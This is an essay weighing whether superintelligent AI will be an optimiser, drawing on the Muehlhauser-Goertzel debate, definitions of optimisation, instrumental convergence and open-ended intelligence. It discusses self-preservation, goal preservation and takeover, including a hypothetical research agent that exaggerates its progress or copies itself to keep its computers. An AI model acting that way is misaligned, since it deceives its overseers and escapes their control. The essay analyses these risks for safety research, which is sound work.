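# Are superintelligent systems optimisers? What the description explains and what it leaves out

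## The 2012 exchange and what "optimiser" can mean

A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking. Theories of its behaviour often describe it as an optimiser, roughly, something that steers the world towards outcomes that rank high by some standard. Much of the worry about superintelligence rests on this description, because a machine that can reliably bring about whatever ranks high by its standard could harm people if that standard doesn't suit them. Critics answer that the description is too narrow, or that it applies a human idea to minds it won't fit.

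Luke Muehlhauser and Ben Goertzel debated this in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (2012). Muehlhauser ran the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that studied the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle about as wide a range of problems as a person can. Goertzel chaired the AGI company Novamente and was developing his own system, OpenCog. By April 2012 they had reached an impasse over whether a superintelligence would pursue a stupid goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had claimed that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on which final goals it could have. Goertzel allowed that this might be true in principle but doubted it in practice. He thought it very unlikely that a superintelligence would tile the cosmos with images of Mickey Mouse. Muehlhauser could not see why a system would judge its own final goal stupid and drop it.

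On 19 April Muehlhauser suggested replacing the word "intelligence", which he thought was hindering the discussion, with "optimization power". He meant, roughly, how well an agent can arrange the world to match its ranking of outcomes, whatever that ranking is, across many different environments. He expected machines to have vastly more of this power than humans within a century or two, and thought they would almost certainly use it for something other than what humans want.

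His reasons for preferring the term appear in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) pointed out that people overwhelmingly associate intelligence with good traits, and so come to expect a very intelligent machine to be honest or modest as well. "Optimization power" doesn't have those associations. A machine that aims at paperclips will be very good at making them, but the term doesn't imply that it will ever decide it has made enough. Muehlhauser and Helm also considered the concept free of anthropomorphism, because it applies to any agent, whether human, animal or machine.

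Goertzel attacked it as a human concept all the same. In his reply of 20 April, Goertzel called it "rather naive and narrow-minded" to view superhuman minds as optimisation powers, and compared this to a dog viewing a human as an "eating and mating power". The dog has a point. Humans do eat and mate, and some of their behaviour makes sense on that basis, but a great deal of it does not make sense in those terms or in any others available to a dog. Optimisation, for Goertzel, is one of the concepts that happen to matter to humans. His reply contains three separate claims:

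1. Human concepts will not explain most of a superintelligence's behaviour.
2. Human concepts will not explain most of its internal structure and dynamics.
3. What it does may not be usefully describable as optimising anything.

He offered the first two claims as a bet. For the third, he said only that he was not confident the description would be useful, which is much weaker than saying it would fail. Some of the claims can also be true without the others. A beginner playing a strong chess program may understand neither its moves nor its code, but "it is playing to win" is still the most useful thing the beginner could know about it.

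In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012), Goertzel defined intelligence as "achieving complex goals in complex environments" and said that this definition guided his practical work, so he did not object to talk of goals as such. But it bothered him that the definition separated the goal from the methods for reaching it. Muehlhauser readily admitted that his own preferred definition, "efficient cross-domain optimization", did the same.

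The exchange ended without an answer to the dog example. On 1 May Muehlhauser referred readers to a 2007 paper in which Steve Omohundro argued that advanced systems will converge on optimising behaviour, and he gave Goertzel the last word. Goertzel complained that intuition was guiding the reasoning on both sides, including his own hopes for OpenCog.

### Goals, utility functions and training

Muehlhauser's definition relies on a preference ordering, which only ranks outcomes from worst to best. An ordering is enough for a system that can pick its outcome directly, but not when actions have uncertain results. An example from the discussion beneath *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of ways to quantify optimisation, has five outcomes, ranked from A (worst) to E (best). One action gives a 30% chance of B and a 70% chance of D. Another gives a 40% chance of A and a 60% chance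 of E. The ordering doesn't determine which action is better, because that depends on how much better E is than D.

A utility function fills the gap by giving each outcome a number. If A to E are worth 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, the two actions tie, with an average of 2.4 each. If E is worth 5 instead, the second action has the higher average, at 3. An agent that always takes the action with the highest average is maximising expected utility. In 2012, Muehlhauser and Helm had in mind this sort of machine, whose design includes a utility function over states of the world as a part that somebody could in principle identify.

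Developers build today's leading AI systems differently. They start with a neural network, a mathematical function with a vast number of adjustable quantities, or weights, initially set more or less at random. A training program gives the network an example, measures how far its output is from the desired one, calculates which way to adjust each weight to reduce the error, and adjusts it slightly. It repeats this an enormous number of times. The usual version of this procedure is called gradient descent. *Mesa-Optimization*, an introductory forum post, explains that developers use this approach because it is much easier to find the direction in which the weights should change than to find the right weights outright.

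The developers choose the measure of error but do not write a goal into the network. Training may or may not produce something there that should be called a goal.

### Four meanings of the word

People who disagree about whether such a system is an optimiser are often using the word differently.

Muehlhauser's usage came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Singularity Institute. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, uses "optimiser" in a behavioural sense, to mean something that steers reality into regions high in its preference ordering, however it works. His example is the chess computer Deep Blue. An opponent will find it much easier to predict that Deep Blue will win than to predict its moves or the final position. With a billiard table, by contrast, one normally has to follow every collision after a shot to know where the balls will stop. On this view, describing a system in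 terms of goals is useful when it makes prediction easier than tracking the machinery would.

Alex Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, also looked at where things end up, but used a different test. His "optimizing system" is a physical system that tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction, and keeps doing so when something disturbs it. For example, a program can find the square root of two by gradient descent, starting with a guess of 1.0 and repeatedly adjusting it to bring its square closer to 2. If somebody overwrites the guess with another number halfway through, the program may take more or less time, but it reaches the same answer. Most software would crash or print nonsense if its data were changed like this. A team of builders with materials and a blueprint behaves like the square root program. If a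 visitor knocks down some walls overnight, the builders put them up again. Billiard balls fail the test because moving one changes where they all come to rest. A satellite also fails, because it stays in whatever new orbit a nudge gives it.

Flint's definition is based on whether a system recovers from disturbance, whereas Yudkowsky's is based on how improbable the result is. Flint's also drops the assumption that one part of the system optimises the rest. A tree that loses a branch keeps growing towards full size, but we can't sensibly divide it into a part that optimises and a part that is optimised. The property also comes in degrees. A ball in a valley has it weakly, but if we add a robot whose task is to get the ball to the bottom, the combined system can cope with barriers that would have stopped the ball alone.

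A third definition, the structural sense, concerns what happens inside a system. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, call a system an optimiser if it internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". Behaviour alone therefore cannot settle whether a system is an optimiser. They borrow an example from Daniel Filan (2018), in *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it runs no algorithm to do so. A designer did the searching earlier, when looking for a shape that would work.

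Hubinger and colleagues use the bottle cap to distinguish a system's purpose, which is what some process optimised it to do, from its goal, which is what the system itself optimises for, if anything. Every AI system has a purpose, but it is much less obvious whether it has a goal, and the two can differ. Suppose that developers train an agent to reach the doors in a series of mazes, and that every door in training is red. The agent's purpose is to reach doors. An agent that has learned to look for red things will do just as well in training as one that looks for doors, and the difference will show only in a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors.

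In the fourth and much thinner meaning, people call something an optimiser merely because it is an optimised system, which means that an optimising process shaped it, whether or not it optimises anything itself. The bottle cap is an optimised system, and so is a neural network that sorts photographs, which typically has low error as its purpose but does no search internally.

These meanings are easy to confuse. Joar Skalse's *Two senses of "optimizer"* (2019) gives an example of each without the other. A program that solves systems of linear constraints runs an optimisation algorithm but does not push its surroundings in any particular direction. A simple learning agent that works from a table of stored values does no internal search, yet it comes to push its surroundings systematically in one direction. Skalse found the confusion in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which suggests that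 software searching hard enough for the answer to a problem might hit on a plan to acquire more computers and remove people who could interrupt it. Skalse saw no argument for the step from searching to acting on the world. A reply beneath the post argued that software may not make that change by itself, but a training procedure can make it from outside, by adjusting a network that already searches until it also steers its surroundings. That is a reasonable answer for trained systems, but it depends on what the training favours.

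### A thermostat, a chess program, natural selection and a human

Four familiar cases show how much turns on the choice of meaning.

| | Behavioural sense | Flint's optimising system | Structural sense | Optimised system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes, trivially | Yes, together with heater and room | No | Yes |
| Chess program | Yes | Yes, within a game | Yes | Yes |
| Natural selection | Mostly | Loosely | Only on a generous reading | No |
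| Human | Often | Yes, for many projects | In part | Yes |

The thermostat passes three of the tests, which suggests that they demand little. It keeps a room near a set temperature, and the room returns to that temperature after someone opens a window. But it only compares one reading with one number. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), which sorts systems by whether they count as agents, excludes it for this reason. Calling it an optimiser adds nothing even in the behavioural sense, because "it switches the heating on below 20 degrees" predicts everything that talk of preferences would. Much more impressive systems may belong in the same class. In *Selection vs Control* (2019), Abram Demski described plants as very complex thermostats, with no target explicitly represented anywhere. He thought guided missiles mostly belonged there too, because a missile can carry a simple model of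 the world and still steer by formula, without comparing plans.

A conventional chess program clearly meets all three definitions. It is designed to consider many moves, score the positions they lead to and pick the best move, so it meets the structural definition. It also wins from a wide range of positions whatever its opponent tries, so it meets the two outcome-based definitions.

Natural selection is harder to classify. It accumulates improvements that no random shuffling would produce, and Yudkowsky counts it as an optimisation process, though a stupid one by human standards because it uses so much time and material. He makes an exception for populations in which one variant of a gene beats a second, the second beats a third, and the third beats the first. Such a population goes round in a circle with no consistent ordering to climb, and Yudkowsky denies that it is optimising at all.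 Flint's definition fits a population that recovers its adaptations after a setback, but it fits less well when the environment changes and the target changes with it. Hubinger and colleagues, who use the structural sense, treat evolution as an optimiser that selects organisms for genetic fitness, but warn that the analogy will not "live up to intense scrutiny". It fails here because their own definition seems to require an explicit representation of fitness, and nothing in nature holds one.

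Humans are a mixed case, according to Hubinger and colleagues, because some of their behaviour consists of heuristics that evolution selected in advance and some comes from goal-directed search in the brain. That search lets people build things evolution never prepared them for, such as computers. People's goals can also differ from the purpose evolution shaped them for. Selection favoured reproductive success, but some people decide not to have children, so if humans are optimisers, reproductive success is not what they optimise for. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) uses a phrase from evolutionary psychology to describe humans as "adaptation-executors rather than fitness-maximizers".

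What would count against Goertzel depends on the sense of "optimiser". A superintelligence produced by training would be an optimised system by construction, and he could accept that without giving up any of his claims. Muehlhauser was using the behavioural sense, so the two disagree directly over claim 3. The structural sense bears on claim 2, which is about internal structure. If researchers examined a superintelligence and found that it mostly ran a search against a represented objective, human concepts would explain a good part of its internal workings after all.

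### Measuring optimisation power

Muehlhauser's phrase has a mathematical version. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed to measure how small a target a process hits. Take the outcome that actually occurred, add up the probability of every outcome at least as good, and ask how likely it was that a result of that quality would have turned up with no optimiser at work. The power in bits is the base-2 logarithm of one over that probability:

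optimisation power = log₂(1 / default probability of an outcome at least this good)

Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely outcomes and a system brings about the 4th best. Four outcomes are at least that good, so the default probability of doing at least that well is 4/1,024, or 1/256. The system has therefore exerted log₂(1,024/4) = 8 bits of optimisation. The best outcome would have scored 10 bits and the worst zero. Each bit halves the set of possible outcomes, so 20 bits is enough to hit a target of about one in a million.

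The number depends on how the outcomes are ordered. If the ordering is reversed, so that the best outcome becomes the worst, the same event is the 1,021st best of 1,024 and worth about 0.004 bits, though the system hasn't changed. An observer who ranked whatever happened as the best outcome could even assign 10 bits to ten tosses of a coin, since any particular run of heads and tails is one of 1,024 equally likely ones. Yudkowsky saw this problem and allowed describing a system as an optimiser only where stating what it wants and how powerful it is shortens the account of what it does. Someone still has to supply the ordering, however. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) makes the general point that the observer attributes the goal, and a different observer might attribute a different one to the same system.

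The score also depends on the baseline. If the ordering stays the same but one of the four best outcomes would have happened a quarter of the time without the optimiser, the same result is worth 2 bits, not 8. In the discussion beneath *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, one commenter observed that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, so a person's score may reflect their surroundings more than their ability. The commenter concluded that choosing the default distribution is "the entire problem, basically". Another worried that the more an observer knows about how a system works, the less surprising its results become, until nothing counts as an optimiser. The reply was that surprise is measured against the assumption that no optimiser is present, and knowing about the optimiser doesn't change that assumption. This answers the second objection, but it leaves open what the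 world would have looked like without the optimiser, which is hard to say for anything larger than a board game.

The measure also ignores the resources used, so exhaustive search can score very well however long it takes. For that reason, Yudkowsky suggested dividing by the resources used before calling the result intelligence. He offered the measure as an ideal to approximate and never claimed that anyone could compute exact figures outside small, formal problems. It also rates a single outcome against a single ordering, whereas the power that Muehlhauser described ranges over many orderings and many environments. Muehlhauser's prediction of machines with "vastly greater-than-human optimization power" is intelligible, but there is no agreed scale for measuring that power.

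This gives Claim 3 some support. If a superintelligence ranked outcomes by features of the world that humans have no words for, humans could not write down its ordering or calculate a score from it. But they might not need the whole ordering to recognise optimisation. Yudkowsky imagined explorers who find alien machinery in space with power cables made of flexible superconductors, good at high temperatures and high currents. The explorers don't know what the electricity is for, but they can tell that the cables are extremely good at moving it and infer that something optimised them.

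## The case that a superintelligence will be an optimiser

People who expect a superintelligence to be an optimiser rely on partial knowledge, much like Yudkowsky's explorers. They can't say what it will do, but they think they can say something about where it will end up and how it will treat obstacles. Their case has four steps:

1. People can often foresee what a capable agent will achieve without foreseeing how.
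2. Only a system that keeps finding ways round obstacles can complete long, unfamiliar tasks.
3. To find those ways, the system has to propose plans, predict their results and evaluate them.
4. Such a system has reasons to protect itself, keep its goals and gather resources, almost whatever its goals are.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend all four steps in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) and its online supplement. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute. Other writers accept some steps and doubt the rest.

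### Predicting the result without the moves

In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky imagines a friend driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict any of the friend's turns, but he is confident that they will reach the airport. He would be just as confident if the friend lived across town and every turn were different. He only needs to know that the friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough and knows the city.

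Yudkowsky plays chess too badly to tell the moves of the world champion Garry Kasparov from those of an ordinary grandmaster, and would guess the same move for either. But because he believes Kasparov is the better player, he can still predict that Kasparov will win, and that prediction could prove false.

*Vingean uncertainty*, an article on reasoning about smarter agents, shows what is gained by believing that an agent is an optimiser. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, a weak player assigns a probability to every legal option, perhaps 5% to each of 20. An imaginary machine, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using those probabilities. The player's forecast for any single move is the same for both machines, but the player expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. A strange move by Deep Blue probably exploits something the player missed, while one by RandomBlue is probably a blunder.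 Knowing that Deep Blue is trying to win, and is good at it, therefore adds information that the move-by-move forecast lacks. A player with unlimited computing power could recover that information by working out where every line of play leads, but no real player has enough computing power to do so.

Readers of *Belief in Intelligence* objected that a pinball also takes an unpredictable path to a predictable place. One reply was that anybody who knows the chances at each bounce can work out that the ball will reach the bottom, without considering where it is "trying" to go. Knowing the chances of each of Kasparov's moves is not enough to work out that he will win. Another reader classed the driver and Kasparov with a thermostat, since all three are control systems. This comparison limits the argument, because a system can produce this kind of predictability without much of a mind.

 

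The forecast also depends on knowing the goal. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Taking the AI's Perspective*, part of the book's supplement, that people can still rule out some behaviour when the goal is strange. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed giving a superintelligence the single goal of finding simple explanations for what it observes. He expected it to protect humans because they produce science and art. Yudkowsky replied at a 2009 conference that the machine could do far better by building devices that turn a short seed into complicated output, and then revealing the seed. A superintelligence would probably find an even better method. But if a human can already see a more efficient way to serve the goal than keeping people around, the goal gives no reason to expect the machine to keep them.

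### Why long tasks call for something like wanting

The airport example assumes a competent driver. *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things in the behaviorist sense* (Soares, 2023) gives a reason to expect AI systems to become like that driver. At the time, AI systems were poor at long tasks, such as large, novel engineering projects, and showed little sign of wanting anything. Some people took this apparent lack of wants as good news and asked when those who had predicted goal-driven AI would change their minds.

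Soares replied that the two observations were more or less the same fact. Long projects go wrong in unforeseen ways. A system that switched targets after each setback would rarely finish, so a system that reliably finishes must keep returning to the same target. He calls this wanting "in the behaviorist sense" and makes no claim about feelings or internal machinery. In an example he borrows from Yudkowsky, a blender spits out oranges, crawls to the pantry, fills itself with apples and plugs itself in. It would be reasonable to talk about that blender's goals, whatever was inside it, although nobody would normally say that a blender wants to blend apples.

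Soares admits that the point is almost a tautology. If wanting an outcome means reaching it despite a wide variety of obstacles, then anything that reliably completes tasks full of obstacles wants something by definition. The substantive claim is that real tasks involve enough surprises to require a general skill at overcoming them, which no list of prepared responses could replace. Soares also claims, with less argument, that a system with this skill may pursue a mix of things that correlated with success in training rather than what its developers intended, and that it will treat an attempt to shut it down as another obstacle.

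Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, explained in a review beneath the post why the connection matters. He described an investor who complains that AI systems don't doggedly pursue long-term goals and pays people to fix that, while a safety researcher is relieved by the same shortcoming. If the investor succeeds, the researcher no longer has that reason to be relieved. Byrnes still voted against including the post in a selection of the best posts from 2023, because he found it vague and thought it ignored the real counterarguments.

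The 2025 book uses "want" in nearly the same way. In *Resources for Chapter 3*, Yudkowsky and Soares explain that an AI wants something if it behaves as though it does, reliably steering towards certain outcomes and adapting when circumstances change. *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, summarises their view as saying that AI has no desires of its own but people can reason as though it did. This summary slightly overstates their position, which leaves open whether AI will have desires like ours.

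In *The Road to Wanting*, Yudkowsky and Soares trace such behaviour through a series of animals. The entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre watched a digger wasp drag a cricket to her burrow and leave it at the entrance while she went in to inspect. When he moved the cricket a few inches, she dragged it back and inspected the burrow again. He repeated this forty times with the same result. A wasp from another colony of the same species took the cricket straight in after two or three rounds. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that natural selection kept producing flexible animals like the second wasp because general strategies work against more kinds of obstacle.

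Evidence from animals may not apply to machines, however. Eric Drexler (2025), in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, points out that every intelligence we know arose through biological evolution, which has shaped our intuitions about intelligence. Animals that didn't keep trying to stay alive left few descendants, whereas developers can train an AI system on tasks in which its survival makes no difference. Drexler's point weakens the analogy with animals, but Soares's main argument rests on what long tasks require, which is the same for a machine.

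### From persistence to planning

The case so far is about behaviour, and the next step is about what must happen inside a system for it to behave this way in unfamiliar situations.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare a driver who has memorised a list of turns with one who has learned a street map. Both can make the usual journey, but only the driver with the map can work out a route between two new places. The map is a model of the world, and to use it the driver also needs a way to search for routes and evaluate where they lead.

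A well-known puzzle, in which someone has to cut a hole in an ordinary sheet of paper and climb through it, calls for the same three abilities. Most people have no ready-made response, but they can imagine a pattern of cuts, predict the hole it would make, see that it is too small and try another. Heuristics, meaning learned responses that compare no alternatives, help people choose which cuts to try first, and with practice can replace the search altogether. But on a new problem the solver has to check whether an idea will work, and a system that does this against a goal it represents is an optimiser in the structural sense.

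Yudkowsky and Soares treat planning as a matter of degree. They argue that if it had been useless below the human level, a mouse's brain would have stayed as small as a spider's and used as little energy. They also don't expect a mind to divide into neat compartments. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering* defines intelligence by the work it does, just as an engine is an engine whether it contains burning fuel or a hamster. Yudkowsky and Soares cite a coherence theorem in support, but such theorems describe a system's choices and don't specify the machinery that produces them.

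A system can also produce good plans while doing little planning of its own, as Byrnes explains in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025). Developers first train a large language model to predict text, most of it written by people. Byrnes argues that when such a model produces a step in a skilful plan, the main reason is that a human would have written something like it in similar circumstances. He illustrates this with invented odds of the model proving a difficult theorem:

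| Stage of training | Chance of a correct proof |
|---|---|
| Before any training | 1 in 10⁵⁰ |
| After learning to predict text | 0.1% |
| After training on ratings of its answers | 1% |
| After training on problems with checkable answers | 30% |

If each doubling of the chance counts as one bit, training to predict text contributes about 156 bits and all later training about 8. The later stages use reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. Byrnes warned that his account might stop being true if developers scaled up reinforcement learning on checkable problems, because this training selects for success by any means.

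Byrnes expects a different kind of AI to replace language models eventually. It would learn more like a brain does, entirely from reward, and would take actions because they were part of an explicit plan it wanted to carry out. He accepts the structural claim for such a system. Whether the claim holds for language models depends on how far their abilities go beyond what people have already written down. Imitation can make a system quite capable at familiar work, but it doesn't explain well how one would far exceed the best humans. So he thinks a language model could become superintelligent only with far more selection for competence.

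### What almost any goal gives reason to do

Yudkowsky could predict his friend's arrival because he knew where his friend was heading. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that we can predict some things about an agent even if we don't know its final goal. Some intermediate goals would help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He calls this the instrumental convergence thesis.

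Survival is the simplest example. An agent whose goal extends into the future can usually do more to achieve it if it survives, so it has a reason to survive even if it places no value on its own existence. It has a similar reason to preserve the goal itself. An agent that wants paperclips will expect fewer of them if its future self wants something else, so it has a reason to prevent the change. This is why Muehlhauser could not see what would lead a superintelligence to drop a final goal as stupid, since doing so would usually be a mistake judged by that goal. Bostrom considers preserving goals even more fundamental than survival for software, which can copy itself and need not care which copy survives.

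He allows several exceptions. An agent might adopt a new final goal of keeping its promises, so that others will trust it enough to make a deal. It might delete a part of its utility function that is unlikely ever to be worth the resources needed to store it. In both cases the change serves goals that the agent already has. An agent might also have a final goal about its own character, such as becoming compassionate. That agent could outgrow a stupid goal, as Goertzel expected, but only because it started with a goal that favoured doing so.

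Resources are useful for almost anything, and Bostrom thinks that advanced technology would make them very easy to gather. A superintelligence could launch one self-replicating spacecraft whose descendants could colonise much of the observable universe. Even an agent that cared only about its home planet could use those resources to defend it. The argument is weaker for an agent that lacks such technology or has equally powerful rivals, since the drawbacks of expansion may then outweigh the benefits.

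Bostrom thinks we can predict a superintelligence's intermediate goals without being able to predict how it will pursue them. For example, it might gather resources by means that no human would think of, perhaps using undiscovered physics. Goertzel could therefore be right that human concepts will fail to explain most of what a superintelligence does, even if Bostrom is right about what it will be trying to obtain.

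### A six-month research project

Suppose a laboratory asks an AI agent to find out within six months whether a new alloy becomes superconducting under pressure. The agent has a budget, some computers and a team of technicians who carry out its instructions.

The director can expect a reliable answer by June without knowing which experiments the agent will run. This expectation requires only the behavioural sense of "optimiser" and some evidence that the agent is good at such work. In the second month, the agent discovers that its magnets are too weak. It orders stronger ones, the supplier cancels, and it redesigns the apparatus around the magnets it has. Soares would say that it wants to finish the experiment, which also requires only the behavioural sense. A manual with instructions for every mishap would produce the same behaviour, if somebody had foreseen each one.

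The structural sense matters when the director asks why the agent would cope with unforeseen mishaps. According to the planning argument, if the agent has a model of the apparatus, it can try out changes in the model and keep those that would still settle the question about the alloy.

In the fourth month, the laboratory considers lending the agent's computers to another team. Suppose that the agent's model includes those computers and the people who control them, and that it scores plans only by whether they answer the question. Plans in which it keeps the computers will then tend to score higher, so it might argue for keeping them, exaggerate its progress or copy itself elsewhere. Its record with magnets and suppliers gives little reason to expect such behaviour. The prediction comes from assumptions about how the agent chooses plans and how much of the world those plans cover. One could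 define "optimiser" in the behavioural sense broadly enough to include overcoming human interference, but then the agent's laboratory record would no longer show that it is one.

### Planning within one domain

Critics can accept that a capable system searches for plans but deny that its goals reach beyond the task. A chess program searches thoroughly, but it does nothing if its opponent refuses to move the program's pieces for it. Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition* describes such a program as a consequentialist, meaning that it chooses actions by their expected results, but only within a narrow domain.

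In the forum dialogue *Context-dependent consequentialism*, Matt MacDermott argues that a far more knowledgeable system could have similar limits. It might choose chess moves by looking ahead but choose jokes by repeating ones it has heard, without considering their effect. It could also understand how to seize control of computer chips without including that among the plans it considers. MacDermott thinks breadth of knowledge and breadth of planning are probably separate. The sceptical essay *Two Tales of AI Takeover* similarly treats consequentialist planning as a further assumption, though it expects future AI to be goal-directed. And a system that is good at finding actions that would bring about one result may be equally good at finding actions that would bring about the opposite, which suggests that it is skilled at answering questions, not that it prefers either result.

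One reply is that valuable tasks usually span several domains. The alloy project involves suppliers, budgets and staff as well as physics, so training that rewards success on such projects will tend to extend planning to all of them. Restricting a system to answering questions may not help much either. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that good predictions often require experiments, and that an experimenter who finds the magnets too weak has to change the plan. A developer can also connect a question-answering model to a program that repeatedly prompts it for the next step and carries out that step. The combined system may keep pursuing a target even if the model alone would not.

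These replies make it likely that useful systems will plan over broad domains. They don't show that those domains will include the system's own shutdown, or that a developer who chose the system's target will be unable to change it. MacDermott's distinction could therefore still hold, though commercial pressure makes that less likely.

Byrnes raises a different limit. He expects a superintelligence to care about the state of the world after it has acted, because wanting ambitious things to happen is the best way to achieve them. But he thinks it could also care about how it acts. A person who sincerely wants to be a good friend applies their full intelligence to being one, and doesn't treat friendship as a rule with loopholes. Byrnes considers three reasons why concern for outcomes might crowd out everything else:

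- **Competition between AIs.** Systems that care only about outcomes might defeat the rest. Byrnes answers that the first superintelligence could prevent rivals from appearing without being so single-minded.
- **Reflection.** A system might discard its other preferences as it thinks them over. He has seen no compelling argument for this, since a system has no reason to optimise harder than it wants to.
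- **Training.** Reinforcement learning might favour systems that pursue reward and nothing else. He takes this seriously, and hopes that a different kind of reward could prevent it, but nobody has yet worked out how to design one.

If Byrnes is right, a superintelligence could be an optimiser in both the behavioural and structural senses, and describing the outcomes it seeks would still leave out some of its reasons for acting.

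### Stopping when the task ends

Developers might try to build AI systems that stop working when people stop using them, as a screwdriver does. A commenter in *Superintelligence 16: Tool AIs*, a reading-group discussion, describes an agent told to solve a problem using no more than a fixed amount of energy and then halt. The agent would not have enough energy to work out how to trick anybody. The proposal assumes that developers already know how to give an agent a goal that stays fixed.

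Bostrom uses an agent whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips to show that a modest goal doesn't guarantee modest behaviour. After making them, the agent could check its count, and then check again. Suppose that success scores 1 and the agent estimates a one-in-a-million chance of a mistake. A check that halves this chance adds 0.0000005 to its expected score. If checking doesn't lower the score and the agent has nothing better to do, it will keep checking and gathering resources for further checks. But if the agent counts its own effort, and each check lowers the score by 0.000001, it will stop. Bostrom limits the example to agents for which gathering more resources has no relevant downside.

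Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that such restraint would last. In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, they argue that a system with many goals will keep acting if even one of them can never be fully satisfied. People want only so much oxygen, but many would keep improving the world as long as they saw easy ways to do it. In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, they add that a system that dislikes effort might build a harder-working one to do its job. They also expect companies to train laziness away. In *Can we just train AIs to be more passive and docile?*, they note that AI laboratories have already retrained models that acted lazily, and that work such as finding a new medical treatment takes initiative.

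The commercial argument is the stronger one, because it relies on things that companies already do. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that restraint would fail in a superintelligence even if developers tried hard to instil it. They base this on a lesson they draw from past research, that pushing the world in some direction is a simpler and more stable pattern for a planner than pushing a little and then stopping. This is a prediction about what training will produce, and they report no experiment that tests it.

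Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, argues in *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* that some AI systems may have unintended preferences that developers can satisfy with few resources. Doing so could reduce the systems' incentive to cheat while they are still too weak to take control. Redwood does not expect this to work indefinitely, and considers the risk of a takeover high once such systems are vastly more powerful than humanity, even if their preferences take few resources to satisfy.

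## The case that optimisation is too narrow a concept for a superintelligence

Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Soares start with a system that has goals and ask what it will do to achieve them. Goertzel came to think that this is the wrong place to start. In his view, a mind makes, revises and drops goals as it grows. Describing a superintelligence by its goals might work for a while, but it would leave out how the system got those goals and which ones it will adopt next. In 2012 he had little more than the dog comparison to offer, but he has since adopted a theory of intelligence to replace optimisation.

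### Fitting a utility function to anything

In *Superintelligence*, a review of Bostrom's book of the same name, Goertzel (2015) accepted that it might be mathematically possible to model whatever a finite system does with some utility function, but he compared this to Ptolemy's epicycles. Ptolemy had each planet move on a small circle whose centre moved on a larger one. With enough circles one can fit almost any path, so we learn little from a good fit about why the planets move. Similarly, a utility function that gives 1 to exactly what a system did and 0 to everything else fits perfectly, but it can't be used to predict what the system will do tomorrow.

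Goertzel thinks utility functions fit people in roughly this way. People's goals shift constantly and have only limited influence on what they do. Economists have struggled to model even economic behaviour with utility functions, and he expects the method to do worse with art, science or romance. But this evidence could mean either that intelligence has little to do with maximising anything, or that humans are not intelligent enough to pursue their goals consistently. If the second is true, a superintelligence would fit the description better than people do.

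His own design, OpenCog, is an awkward case for him because its programmers give it explicit, formal goals. He described it as far more goal-driven than any human. Even so, he expected that in a complex environment its goals would guide it without rigorously driving it. Other processes run alongside the pursuit of goals and can help redefine those goals. The goals the programmers supply might only help the system get started.

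In 2012 Goertzel bet that optimisation and other human concepts would not explain most of a superintelligence's behaviour or internal structure. By 2015 he thought it very unlikely that goals and utility functions would describe its intelligence well. He still used his own goal-based definition of intelligence when building AI, but doubted that it would seem relevant to AI systems a thousand years from now. If he had to choose a human concept that would still seem relevant then, he would choose the self-organising complex adaptive system, which is roughly a large set of interacting parts that forms and re-forms its own patterns without a central plan.

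### Intelligence before there is a goal

Goertzel took his alternative from David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas, both then at the Global Brain Institute. In *Open Ended Intelligence*, Weinbaum and Veitas (2015) began with a definition by the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. This definition assumes an agent with a clear boundary, an environment outside it, and a goal that makes some states of the environment better than others. Weinbaum and Veitas wanted to know where the agent, its boundary, its environment and its goal come from.

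Weinbaum and Veitas argue that setting a goal amounts to setting a problem. An agent that only solves the problems it receives isn't fully general, because someone or something else formed them. They consider it absurd to try to fix this by giving the agent a universal goal that covers all possible goals, since anything it does for some of those goals will damage others. An agent that wanted both to flood a valley and to keep it dry would have no reason to open or close the dam. An agent needs a particular goal before any action can be better than another, and they think that arriving at one can take a kind of intelligence that the definition leaves out.

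They are right that the definition leaves this out. But Legg and Hutter measure how well an agent would do across many different tasks, without requiring it to pursue every goal at once. A system with one fixed goal of its own could still do well on all of them. A definition that ignores where minds come from may also predict quite well what a finished mind will do.

Weinbaum and Veitas therefore ask what it means to *become* intelligent. Their answer centres on individuation, the process by which an individual comes to exist as something distinct from its surroundings. Most theories take individuals as given and describe how they change. Following the French philosopher Gilles Deleuze, Weinbaum and Veitas try to assume neither an agent nor a world of objects, and to explain how both could form. In a passage that Goertzel quotes, they describe a process with roughly these steps:

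1. Many different parts interact with one another.
2. The parts are mismatched in some respects, and they adjust to one another until the mismatch is resolved.
3. Some of them become a coordinated group, or "assemblage", whose members exchange information that means something to them.
4. The group becomes distinct from its surroundings, and is now an individual in its own right.
5. The new individual can interact with others, and the process can repeat on a larger scale.

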